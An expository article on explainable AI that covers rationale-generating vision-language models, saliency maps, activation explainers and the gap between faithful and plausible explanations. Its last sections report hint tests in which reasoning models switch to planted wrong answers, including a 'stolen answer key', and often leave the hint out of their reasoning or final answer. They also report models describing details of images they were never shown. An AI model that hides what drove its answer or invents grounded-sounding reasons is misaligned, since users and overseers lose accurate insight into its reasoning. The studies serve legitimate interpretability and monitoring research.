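# Foundation models that generate explanations across tasks and modalities

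## What is a foundation model for explanations?

A foundation model for explanations is a general-purpose AI model that explains the outputs or inner workings of AI systems across many tasks and kinds of data. The idea belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Researchers in that field have mostly built a separate method for each type of model or task, whereas a single large model could do the work of many such methods. No existing model does this for every task, kind of data and system. Partial versions include models that write reasons for answers, pretrained models that score which parts of an input mattered, and language models that describe another model's internal numbers in words.

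### Three ways to explain an X-ray model

Chest X-rays are a convenient example because researchers have used written reasons, maps of important pixels and descriptions of internal activity to explain models that read them. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues trained a neural network to name findings, such as pneumonia, in X-rays (*Fool Me Once?*, 2024). An encoder turns the image into a 7-by-7 grid with 1,024 numbers in each cell, and one branch of the network predicts findings from that grid. A second branch uses the grid and the predicted finding to write out the evidence, stating where the sign is and how large, severe and certain it is. This branch learned from sentences in real radiology reports.

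The researchers also produced saliency maps for the same classifier, which colour the image regions that counted most towards the prediction. Their technique, Grad-CAM, calculates how strongly the score for a finding depends on each of the network's learned visual features, then highlights the places where the influential features are active. The viewer has to work out what the highlighted regions show. This can be an advantage, because a map can highlight things that a sentence in the style of a radiology report would be unlikely to mention, such as annotations on the image. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, maps of correct COVID-19 predictions highlighted the lower lungs and the margins of the heart, which is medically sensible, but some also highlighted heart-monitor wiring, breathing tubes and annotations.

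The description of internal activity comes from work on a different X-ray model, MAIRA-2, which drafts the findings section of a radiology report. As a neural network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in that input. At layer 15 of MAIRA-2, each activation has 4,096 numbers, which nobody can interpret directly. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to re-express each activation as a mixture of recurring patterns, called features, from a set of 16,384. They then showed GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, text samples that switched a feature on and samples that did not, and asked it to describe the feature. One description was "Presence of atelectasis in imaging findings" (atelectasis is a partial collapse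 of the lung).

Good descriptions were rare. The researchers tested each one by having a language model use only the description to predict whether the feature would be active on new samples. Only 288 features (1.8%) had descriptions that scored above 0.75, where random guessing scores about 0.5, and 46% had descriptions that scored below 0.5.

### The basic terms

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they train the model on a task whose answers are already in the data, such as guessing a missing word in a sentence, so nobody has to label anything. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples from the task they want it to do. Kazmierczak,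 Berthier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* that how much data counts as "broad" is a matter of opinion, and that researchers disagree about which networks qualify as foundation models.

The simplest form of fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A low-rank adapter lets developers fine-tune a model by training far fewer numbers. If a layer's weights form a d × d matrix W, developers freeze W and learn a correction BA, so that the layer computes with W + BA. B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × d matrix, where r is far smaller than d. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with roughly 16.8 million in W. Removing the adapter restores the original model, so one set of frozen weights can serve as the model under study and, with an adapter attached, as the model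 that explains it.

The target model (also called the subject, donor or monitored model) is the model under study, and the explainer is the model that produces the explanation. The two can overlap, as in Kayser and colleagues' system, where the text branch shares an encoder with the classifier it explains. They can also be entirely separate models, as when GPT-4o described the features of MAIRA-2. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) covers both arrangements, with the open language model Qwen3-8B as the target and either Qwen3-8B itself or the unrelated Llama-3.1-8B trained as the explainer.

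### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work had often run together. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. (For a description of an activation, the matching question is whether the words fit what the vector represents.)

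An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations. Its training rewards sentences like the ones people write, but doesn't tie them to the computation behind the prediction. Kayser and colleagues' text branch fits this description rather well, because it learned from reports that radiologists wrote in ordinary clinical work to give the evidence for their own findings, not the classifier's.

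*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example of a plausible explanation that cannot be faithful. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only language model on ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, after removing the X-rays. On held-out questions, the model beat every leading image-reading model in their comparison and outscored radiologists by more than ten percent on average, using cues in the wording of the questions and patterns in how the benchmark was built. It also wrote explanations, some of which Asadi and colleagues could not tell apart from the human-written reference explanations. Such an explanation may cite a shadow at the base of the lung, but the model could not have based its answer on that shadow because it had no image.

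The same thing can happen when the image is present. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that deep-learning systems for detecting COVID-19 relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. The systems looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. If someone attached a report-style text generator to such a system, it would describe hazy patches in the lungs, and a doctor might well agree, but the text would not mention the actual basis of the prediction.

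Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst one available. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and takes it for the model's reasoning. Kayser and colleagues found evidence that readers do rely on fluent text. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to review 80 X-rays each, with the AI's suggestion either alone or accompanied by a written reason, a saliency map, or both. Written reasons on their own made participants rely on the AI too much, and adding the map reduced this overreliance. In one case, participants accepted the AI's incorrect suggestion of bleeding in the lungs, which came with an explanation that expert radiologists had rated highly.

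Those ratings measured another quality, correctness, or whether the medical statements in the explanation are true. A correct explanation can still be unfaithful, and a faithful explanation of a bad decision should contain some false medical statements.

Faithfulness is hard to test. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not be asked to judge it, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users without being faithful. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although every highlight misstates what the model used. By the same argument, the clinicians' performance in Kayser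 and colleagues' study is evidence about whether the explanations are useful, but not about whether they are faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and measure it separately for each model and task. An explanation method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. This makes a general-purpose explainer harder to validate, because a good result on one task would not show that it is faithful on another.

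### Where the proposal came from

In 2021, the usual way to explain a model's behaviour was to apply a separate method from outside. Bommasani and colleagues warned that, with foundation models, such a method could misstate the causes of the behaviour, and its explanations could lead people to trust an unsound model. They raised the alternative of using the foundation model's own generative ability, by training it to produce an answer and a human-readable explanation together.

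They were unenthusiastic about it because such models, they wrote, are exceptionally good at producing fluent content with no grounding in truth, and their self-generated explanations could have the same flaw. Four years later, *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review, also questioned the reliability of text explanations from an added decoder, because the decoder is itself a black box.

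Bommasani and colleagues also warned against generalising from an explanation of a single behaviour. Showing that horizontal lines mattered when a model read one handwritten 7 does not establish that the model uses them to recognise all sevens. Such inferences are riskier with a model that performs many tasks. Even rewording a request for the sentiment of a film review changed the accuracy of GPT-3, then OpenAI's flagship language model, and the researchers asked whether the two wordings might trigger different mechanisms. They left open whether the many adaptations of a foundation model share mechanisms. If so, understanding them may be manageable; otherwise, someone has to analyse each adaptation separately. The prospects for a general explainer also depend on whether mechanisms are shared, since an explainer can only carry over what its targets have in common.

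Two years later, Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues (2023) made the argument from cost. In *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, they reviewed explanation methods that involve more than one kind of data and found that most suited only specific model architectures. Many worked on visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture, and nobody had evaluated them on other tasks that mix pictures and language. The reviewers called model-specific schemes "very restrictive and expensive" and argued that extending existing methods to other tasks and architectures would save research resources and probably improve performance. In *Current Challenges and Future Research Directions in Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a short article that uses the detection of disease markers in breath as its example, three of them again argued that this would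 save research and development effort. Neither text estimates how much.

In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues discussed a model that explains itself, and in 2023, Rodis and colleagues called for extending existing methods. Neither text proposes one pretrained explainer for all models. The proposal for such an explainer combines their ideas. By January 2025, researchers were already using foundation models to help produce explanations. Of the 122 studies of vision models that Kazmierczak and colleagues had collected by then, 96 did this, and 26 dealt with explaining the foundation models themselves.

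The 2021 text also contains an argument against building a foundation model for explanations, although the argument was not about explainers. When many systems derive from one foundation model, they inherit its defects. If a shared explainer had a blind spot, the blind spot would presumably recur in every audit that used the explainer, whereas a collection of separate methods would tend to fail in different places.

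### General in what sense?

"General" can refer to tasks, kinds of data, target models or the questions a user may ask, and a system can be general in one of these respects but narrow in the others.

Generality across tasks means that one explainer handles, say, diagnosis, film reviews and arithmetic. Kayser and colleagues' text branch is not general in this sense, since it writes only about findings on chest X-rays. A modern chatbot is general in a superficial way, because it will write a reason for almost any answer, but the reasons need not be faithful to the input. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025 questions about pictures, in 20 categories across medicine, science and everyday life, but left out the pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, even though there was no image for the descriptions to be faithful to.

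Kinds of data, or modalities, include text, images, audio and tables. There is a practical need to explain systems that combine several of them, such as the self-driving car with cameras, radar and laser sensors that Sun, An and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Review of Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. But a method can be called "multimodal explanation" even if its explainer handles only one kind of input, because Rodis and colleagues apply the label even where the target model takes only images and the explanation consists only of text. An explainer can also take fewer kinds of input than its target. MAIRA-2 works from images and text together, but Bouzid and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the text when they asked for descriptions, because earlier work had questioned how reliably models in GPT-4o's family read X-rays.

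Explanation methods that work across target models predate foundation models. LIME, a well-known technique that Kazmierczak and colleagues describe, can explain practically any target by fitting a simple, readable model to its behaviour around a single input. However, LIME is a procedure rather than a trained explainer, so it has to fit a new model for each input. An explainer trained to read activations can be reused on new inputs, but it is hard to transfer to other target models because every network encodes information in its own way. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations, with a separate explainer for each of four target models. They could apply an explainer to fine-tuned variants of its target without further training, but they did not test it on unrelated models.

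Later work has tried to overcome this limit. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and one that rebuilds the activation from the text. Reusing a pair is practical because an auditor will more likely receive a fine-tuned copy than the original model, and training a new explainer for each copy would cost more than the audit (*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), these pairs work nearly as well on lightly fine-tuned descendants of the original model. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) connects different models to one existing explainer, but it has to learn a small translation module for each one. This is less general than an explainer that gives usable descriptions of an unfamiliar model straight away.

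A saliency map answers only one question, which regions counted towards a prediction, and a written reason also answers only one. The explainers of Karvonen and colleagues accept any question in ordinary language, from whether a sentence is positive to what tone the target model has been told to adopt. The phrase "General-Purpose Activation Explainers" in their subtitle refers to this range of questions and uses. But the training data were all text, and each explainer was specific to one target model and its close relatives.

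## Can one model write reasons for its answers across text and image tasks?

Yes, one model can at least produce the text of such reasons. Since 2023, a single small network has been able to answer questions from seven image datasets and explain its answers, and general-purpose models now do this for both text and images. In each case, the model that gives the answer also writes the explanation. The specialised systems learn to imitate rationales, which are reasons people have written for correct answers.

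### The training objective

A rationale dataset contains questions, correct answers and at least one written reason for each answer. During training, the model reads an input x (text, an image or both) and learns to write a sequence of tokens w₁ to w_T that contains the answer and the rationale. Developers adjust its weights to reduce

L = − Σ log p(w_t | x, w₁, …, w_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over all T tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. This is the ordinary objective for training a language model. If the answer a comes before the rationale r, the sum splits into two parts:

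L = − log p(a | x) − log p(r | x, a).

The first part trains the model to answer correctly. The second trains it to reproduce an explanation written by a person, given the input and the answer. Neither part refers to the computation that produced the model's answer.

### Reasons before, after and alongside the answer

Early systems for images, such as PJ-X, used two networks. In PJ-X, the first network predicts an answer, and the second generates an explanation from the question, the image and that answer (*The Illusion of Competence*, 2024). Whitehouse, Weyde and Madhyastha (2023) object in *Towards a Unified Model for Generating Answers and Explanations* that such an explainer has no access to the process that produced the answer.

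In *NLX-GPT*, Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) had one network write a single sentence containing the answer, then "because", then the reason. They argued that this connects the explanation to the reasoning behind the answer. The connection is looser than "joint generation" suggests, because the network writes from left to right and finishes the answer before it starts the reason. The reason can draw on whatever led to the answer, but it cannot have influenced the answer.

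NLX-GPT can also explain answers it didn't produce. If a user appends another model's answer to the question, NLX-GPT generates a reason for it. That reason comes from NLX-GPT's own interpretation of the picture, since it has no information about how the other model reached its answer. A year later, two of the three NLX-GPT researchers, Sammani and Deligiannis, were more cautious. They wrote in a footnote to *Uni-NLX* (2023) that their explanations are not accounts of a model's decision-making but "supplementary information concerning the predicted outcome".

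Putting the reason first changes the second formula to − log p(r | x) − log p(a | x, r). The model now generates its answer after the reason, so the reason can affect the answer. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders on two open vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and changed nothing else in the prompt.

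Neither giving the reason first nor giving the answer first was better overall. On A-OKVQA, a set of picture questions that also require general knowledge, Qwen2.5-VL got 80.0% of the hard questions right with the reason first and 75.7% with the answer first, a difference of only three questions out of 70. The difference was much larger on e-SNLI-VE, where a model must decide whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score for contradictions (which combines the share of contradictions it found with the share of its contradiction labels that were right) was 79.2 with the reason first and 52.1 with the answer first. LLaVA did better with the answer first, scoring 75.6 compared with 62.4 with the reason first. After Liang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on both orders, answering first was slightly better for every label. Separate tests are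 needed to show whether a reason that comes first determines the answer.

### From text to pictures

Researchers merged text tasks first. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) started from T5, a Google language model that treats every task as turning one text into another. Given "sentiment:" and a film review, T5 writes "positive" or "negative". To get a reason as well, they put the word "explain" in front of the input and trained the model to write, for instance, "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Examples without a reason leave out both the word "explain" and the explanation, so the model can be trained on both kinds of example together.

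They fine-tuned models of 220 million and 11 billion parameters on four datasets. The task in e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and CoS-E consists of commonsense questions; both have free-text rationales. In the other two, on film reviews and reading comprehension, the rationales are passages from the input. The larger model reached 92.3% accuracy on e-SNLI, 82.7% on CoS-E and 99.0% on film reviews. These scores were at or near the best published results, so generating explanations did not reduce its accuracy much.

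Five people then judged each of 100 explanations per dataset. They found that 90% of the model's e-SNLI explanations supported its answer, compared with 78% of the human-written ones. The model scored 94% on film reviews and people scored 99%, while on reading comprehension the scores were 50% and 51%. On CoS-E the model scored 30% and the human rationales 16%, mostly because the human rationales are poor. For example, the recorded reason for answering "printer" to a question about what you fill with ink to print is "health complications".

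With only 100 example rationales, the 11-billion-parameter model wrote free-text explanations that matched the e-SNLI reference wording better than the previous best system's had. Copying out the right passages took far more examples. On film reviews, the score fell to nearly zero as the number of example rationales dropped toward 100.

WT5 is a shared method more than a shared model, since each dataset had its own fine-tuned copy. But Narang and colleagues also showed that a model could learn to explain its answers from one dataset and do the same on another. They mixed e-SNLI with a second collection of sentence pairs that had no explanations, and raters accepted 82% of the explanations the model wrote for the second collection. In the same experiment with two sets of film reviews, raters accepted 94%. Transfer from sentence pairs to commonsense questions worked only after the researchers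 reformatted both datasets to look alike, and even then the model did not always produce an explanation.

NLX-GPT brought the recipe to pictures. It connects the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, to a compressed version of the language model GPT-2, for a total of 182 million parameters. Sammani and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on four datasets:

- VQA-X, with 33,000 questions about photographs
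- ACT-X, with 18,000 pictures of human activities
- e-SNLI-VE, with more than 430,000 examples
- VCR, with 290,000 questions about film scenes

Two of these needed special parts. For e-SNLI-VE, the researchers added a detector that lists objects in the picture, and for VCR they added a way to encode where people and objects are. Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training...*, saw such additions as an obstacle to a general model, and their system, OFA-X, does not use them. It starts from OFA, a model already trained on many tasks, such as captioning and finding objects, and turns each dataset into plain questions. For e-SNLI-VE, the question is whether the image describes a given sentence, and the model answers yes, maybe or no. The main version has 470 million parameters.

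Plüster and colleagues trained one copy of their model on each dataset, then a single model on all 644,100 examples from VQA-X, e-SNLI-VE and VCR. The table gives the figures they reported, including those for earlier systems. People rated how well each explanation justified the answer, and the averaged ratings are on a scale from 0 to 100. Answer accuracy, in per cent, is in brackets.

| Explanations from | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
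|---|---|---|---|
| People (the dataset's rationales) | 89.9 | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| e-UG, a two-network system from 2021 | 71.5 (80.5) | 68.9 (79.5) | 65.1 (69.8) |
| NLX-GPT, one copy per dataset | 83.2 (83.0) | 67.4 (73.9) | no rating |
| OFA-X, one copy per dataset | 89.5 (91.2) | 85.7 (80.9) | 68.9 (71.2) |
| OFA-X, one model for all three | 87.8 (92.6) | 80.4 (78.9) | 77.3 (62.0) |

On two of the datasets, the single-dataset copies of OFA-X wrote explanations that people rated about as highly as human-written ones. In direct comparisons on VQA-X, raters preferred OFA-X's explanation 43.9% of the time and the human one 31.1%. On VCR, where questions are often about what characters intend or feel, they preferred the human explanation 53.4% of the time.

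Training one model on all three tasks lowered explanation ratings slightly on VQA-X and by five points on e-SNLI-VE, but raised them by eight points on VCR. Plüster and colleagues take the VCR result as evidence that varied training improves explanations. This evidence is weaker than it looks because raters only saw explanations of correct answers. The merged model answered fewer VCR questions correctly, and the ones it got right may have been easier to explain. A larger model trained only on VCR, with about 900 million parameters, also reached a rating of 77.8 with 74.9% accuracy, so it achieved the same improvement without losing accuracy.

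Whitehouse and colleagues avoided the selection problem by scoring explanations only on questions that every model in the comparison had answered correctly. Their model, UMAE, is also a fine-tuned OFA. A marker at the start of the input tells it whether to answer, explain a given answer, or do both. On 770 shared questions from A-OKVQA, a pair of separate models for answering and explaining scored 42.4 out of 100 for explanation quality. A single model trained on all three tasks with A-OKVQA scored 45.8, and one also trained on two other datasets scored 46.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to answer and explain together rather than from the extra datasets. These scores measure similarity to the reference rationales, and the study had no human ratings. On VQA-X, UMAE scored 40.7 without having trained on that dataset, while e-UG, which had trained on it, scored 45.4.

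### One model and a million examples

Uni-NLX went furthest in combining tasks in one model. Sammani and Deligiannis kept the design of NLX-GPT but trained one model on seven datasets instead of training seven separate models. Tasks that have no question of their own get a fixed one, such as "What category is this?" for recognising objects, so every example has the same form: a question, an answer, "because" and an explanation. The datasets are VQA-X, A-OKVQA, ACT-X, e-SNLI-VE, VCR and two new ones, which together contain about a million examples. All seven involve images, so Uni-NLX does not cover text-only tasks like those of WT5.

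Sammani and Deligiannis say it performs about as well as the separate models, and better on some tasks. They used only automatic scores, which vary a good deal. One of them, CIDEr, counts the phrases an explanation shares with human references and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. For correctly answered questions in the version with caption pretraining, merging lowered CIDEr from 110.6 to 97.8 on VQA-X and from 93.0 to 78.1 on A-OKVQA. It raised the score from 107.4 to 117.2 on ImageNetX, one of the new datasets, and barely changed it on e-SNLI-VE. One model can therefore replace seven, but its explanations are worse, mainly for questions about everyday photographs.

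Sammani and Deligiannis built the two new datasets because human rationales are slow to collect. For VQA-ParaX, they gave ChatGPT paragraph-long descriptions of 19,561 images and had it write about 123,000 sets of questions, answers and explanations. ChatGPT never saw the images. When asked for "an explanation", it mostly justified answers with remarks such as "it is mentioned in the text that...", which were accurate because it was working from text, but useless as labels for a model that looks at images. The researchers therefore asked for "more information about the answer" instead, which removed the only kind of explanation that reported where the answer had come from.

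The explanations in ImageNetX are even less closely tied to individual pictures. ChatGPT wrote 50 short descriptions of the physical features of each of 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the researchers attached each training description to three photographs from that category. Each photograph's training explanation therefore describes its category, whether or not the features are visible in the photograph. Uni-NLX's explanation for a picture of a bald eagle mentions a wingspan of up to 7 feet, a weight of up to 14 pounds and keen eyesight. The model would have learned to list details like a robin's red breast even if it recognised the bird by its background, although the paper presents them as concepts that influenced the prediction.

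The added data did not clearly help, either. When Sammani and Deligiannis retrained the model without ImageNetX, 94% of its scores on questions about pictures improved, but most scores on the other tasks got worse. Without either new dataset, 58% of scores improved. The model also sometimes restated the question instead of explaining its answer. It explained that some hills were made of sand "because the hills are made of sand", although the instructions to ChatGPT had warned against such trivial explanations. Separate models trained on A-OKVQA and VQA-ParaX did the same.

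Labels can also come from a program. In *REX*, Chen and Zhao (2022) built 1,040,830 explanations from a dataset that already lists the reasoning steps for each question and the objects and relations in each picture. To explain whether the plate on a table is both dirty and silver, their program finds the table, finds the plate, checks both properties and fills in a template that points to the relevant regions. The resulting labels are consistent, but they describe how the question could be solved, and a model that learns to produce those steps may still reach its answer in some other way.

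### Do specialised models still have an advantage?

In 2023, prompting was no substitute for training on rationales. When Whitehouse and colleagues asked the original OFA to explain an answer, it mostly replied with "yes", "no" or a short phrase. Newer general models write full explanations without any such training, and on some tasks they also answer better than the specialised systems. UMAE chose the correct option for 74.6% of A-OKVQA's validation questions. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) reports 84.8% on the same dataset for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 91.0% for GPT-4o, with LLaVA-1.5-7B behind at 69.6%. (The test conditions differed. UMAE, for example, did not see the options along with the question.)

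Fine-tuning has made the most difference in visual entailment, the task in e-SNLI-VE. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model with 11 billion parameters. With a plain prompt, its best accuracy was 44.5%, compared with about 39% for always answering "contradiction". Three worked examples raised this to 48.7%, and fine-tuning raised it to 83.3%. OFA-X, less than a twentieth of the size, had reached 80.9%. Qwen2.5-VL did much better than Llama from a prompt alone, but it also improved with fine-tuning in Liang and colleagues' tests. It improved most on the "neutral" label, where its F1 score rose from 55.1 to 71.0 when it wrote the reason before the answer.

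The rationales probably contribute little to this advantage. When Plüster and colleagues trained OFA to give only answers, it scored 81.4% on e-SNLI-VE, slightly more than the version that also wrote explanations. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on A-OKVQA's human rationales, and its accuracy on the easier questions, which make up most of the dataset, changed by at most 0.3 points. Fine-tuning seems to teach the model where the dataset's annotators drew the line between "neutral" and "contradiction", and what format an answer should take. Liang and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed nearly all the formatting errors that had made some prompted answers unreadable to their scoring program.

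Specialised rationale models are small and still do better on narrow tasks with their own labelling rules, but no longer on general questions about pictures. These comparisons understate what prompting can do now, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the open models have 11 billion parameters or fewer. None of them included human ratings of a general model's explanations against a specialised model's, so it is unclear which are more convincing. A better explanation score also does not guarantee a better answer. *Believing without Seeing*, for example, lists wrong answers whose explanations scored highly for quality.

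### What human rationales teach

People write rationales to justify answers they already have, and their rationales for the same answer can differ. One A-OKVQA question is what some orange vehicles at an airport are for, and the correct answer is air traffic. One annotator gave the reason "There are large planes," and another wrote "They keep an eye on the planes." Either might be acceptable in conversation, but a model can't learn from either which features of the vehicles matter. Chen and Zhao complain that free-form rationales are often inconsistent even for the same decision. After training on rationales like these, LLaVA answered the question correctly, but when it gave its answer before its rationale, it explained that the vehicles carried passengers.

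Models also pick up habits of phrasing. Many rationales in e-SNLI-VE follow a pattern such as "just because... does not mean...", and NLX-GPT adopted it. Plüster and colleagues found racial and gender stereotypes in the human rationales, which training teaches the model to reproduce. Some rationales are not about the picture, because e-SNLI-VE combined pictures with explanations from e-SNLI, which people wrote while comparing a caption with another sentence. They had not seen the images, a problem that ChatGPT's labels later shared.

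The main difficulty, which better rationales would not remove, is that a model can give a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with why it gave its answer. Suppose a model has to name the colour of a banana in a photograph. Sammani and colleagues point out that a model can learn to answer "yellow" from the question alone, because that is nearly always correct in the training data. A person who has to justify the answer will write something like "because the peel is yellow". The training objective gives a model the same credit for this sentence whether it used the image or only the word "banana". A model that used only the word will also answer "yellow" for an overripe, black banana, and may well add that the peel is yellow, because that is what people normally say about yellow bananas.

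Comparing a model's explanations with human ones does not reveal whether the model based them on the image. Pitta and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 Vision, without fine-tuning, all-black images instead of the photographs. When asked whether one of these images showed a man washing dishes indoors, the model answered yes and described a person standing at a sink. The researchers scored its explanations with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how close two texts are in meaning. Explanations of the black images scored about 87.1 out of 100 for similarity to the human explanations, slightly higher than the same model's explanations of the real photographs.

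## Are the written reasons the ones that produced the answer?

The written reasons partly match the ones that produced the answer. Explanations from current models help an observer predict what the models will do, but they often leave out something that changed the answer, and some mislead the observer.

Nobody has a record of a model's true reasons to compare with the reasons it writes, so researchers change something whose effect on the answer they can observe, and check whether the written reasons reflect that effect. They have tested self-explanations and chains of thought. A self-explanation is a reason a model gives for its answer, like the rationales that specialised models learn to imitate. A chain of thought is the step-by-step working a model writes before it answers. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought.

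### Planting a hint

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation of its reasoning should mention the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Three others placed the answer in tags that looked like part of the dataset, described what an automated grader expected, or claimed to come from a stolen answer key. These five hints changed a model's answer 10,276 times, while a sixth, which only reordered the options, rarely worked. Young then used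 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

The models' written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. The type of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% of the time, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time. Someone reading the reasoning would therefore be more likely to spot cheating than deference, although deference is probably the more common problem in ordinary use.

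A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress mention of the hint. That may be too strong, because the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, and short replies naturally leave most things out. But many users see only the final answer, so they would usually not have learned about the hint.

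Hint tests have a serious measurement problem because their results depend on how faithfulness is scored. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases classified 74.4% of the chains of thought as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases that the search had missed raised this to 82.6%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 gave the 69.7% reported above. For the professor hint, the search and panel together gave 97.3%, while Claude gave 53.9%.

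The methods give different results because they test for different things. A model might write that a professor favours B, work through the problem and settle on B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, whereas Claude had to decide whether the model based its answer on the professor's opinion. Neither standard is obviously wrong, but the choice changes the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under the search and panel but seventh under Claude. Comparing faithfulness percentages from studies that used different judges is therefore close to meaningless.

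The test also depends on models falling for hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, expect models to stop doing this as they improve, which would leave researchers with few cases to examine. They call this the "vanishing signal problem". A shortage of cases would not mean that the explanations had become faithful.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

A chain of thought is a short text about an enormous computation, so it has to leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests misclassify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual bad result. On three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the chains of thought that followed a successful hint did not mention it. They then examined these omissions in other ways.

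One way to test whether a chain of thought contributes to the answer is to replace all of it with three dots and see whether the answer changes. The answer changed in more than 20% of the failed cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B when the hint was black squares marking an option. Another method retrains the model to forget a single step of its reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting at least one of the steps changed the answer in at least half of the cases where the method could be applied.

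Zaman and Srivastava also drew 128 responses to each question instead of one. If a model omits the hint only because it has to be selective, some of its other attempts should mention it. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for gemma-3-4b but below 50% for the other two models. Extra attempts hardly raised that chance for the dataset tags and black squares. So incompleteness is a decent explanation for some omissions but a poor one for others. Even where it is a decent explanation, a user who receives only one response may not see the hint mentioned.

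Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the chain of thought written without the hint, and c_h the one written with it. If p is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

Researchers measure the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning. They measure the indirect effect by removing the hint but keeping the reasoning it led to, c_h. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a 10% chance at first, and a 35% chance after the researcher swaps in c_h. The indirect effect is then 25 percentage points, because only the reasoning text changed.

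With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains of thought did not mention the professor. The chains of thought therefore had some influence on the answers.

This is good evidence that the written reasons helped produce the answer, but weaker evidence that a reader can trust them. A professor's opinion might lead a model to write a one-sided argument, which then leads it to the professor's answer. The argument did help cause the answer, but it doesn't tell the reader about the professor's influence, which is what they would most want to know.

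The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of the hint found only 31% of the mentions they had identified by hand, so some texts counted as omitting the hint did mention it. They repeated the dots and forgetting tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

### Editing the input

An input-edit test changes part of the input. If the edit changes the answer, the new explanation should reflect the edit. Pitta and colleagues use black images on a similar principle.

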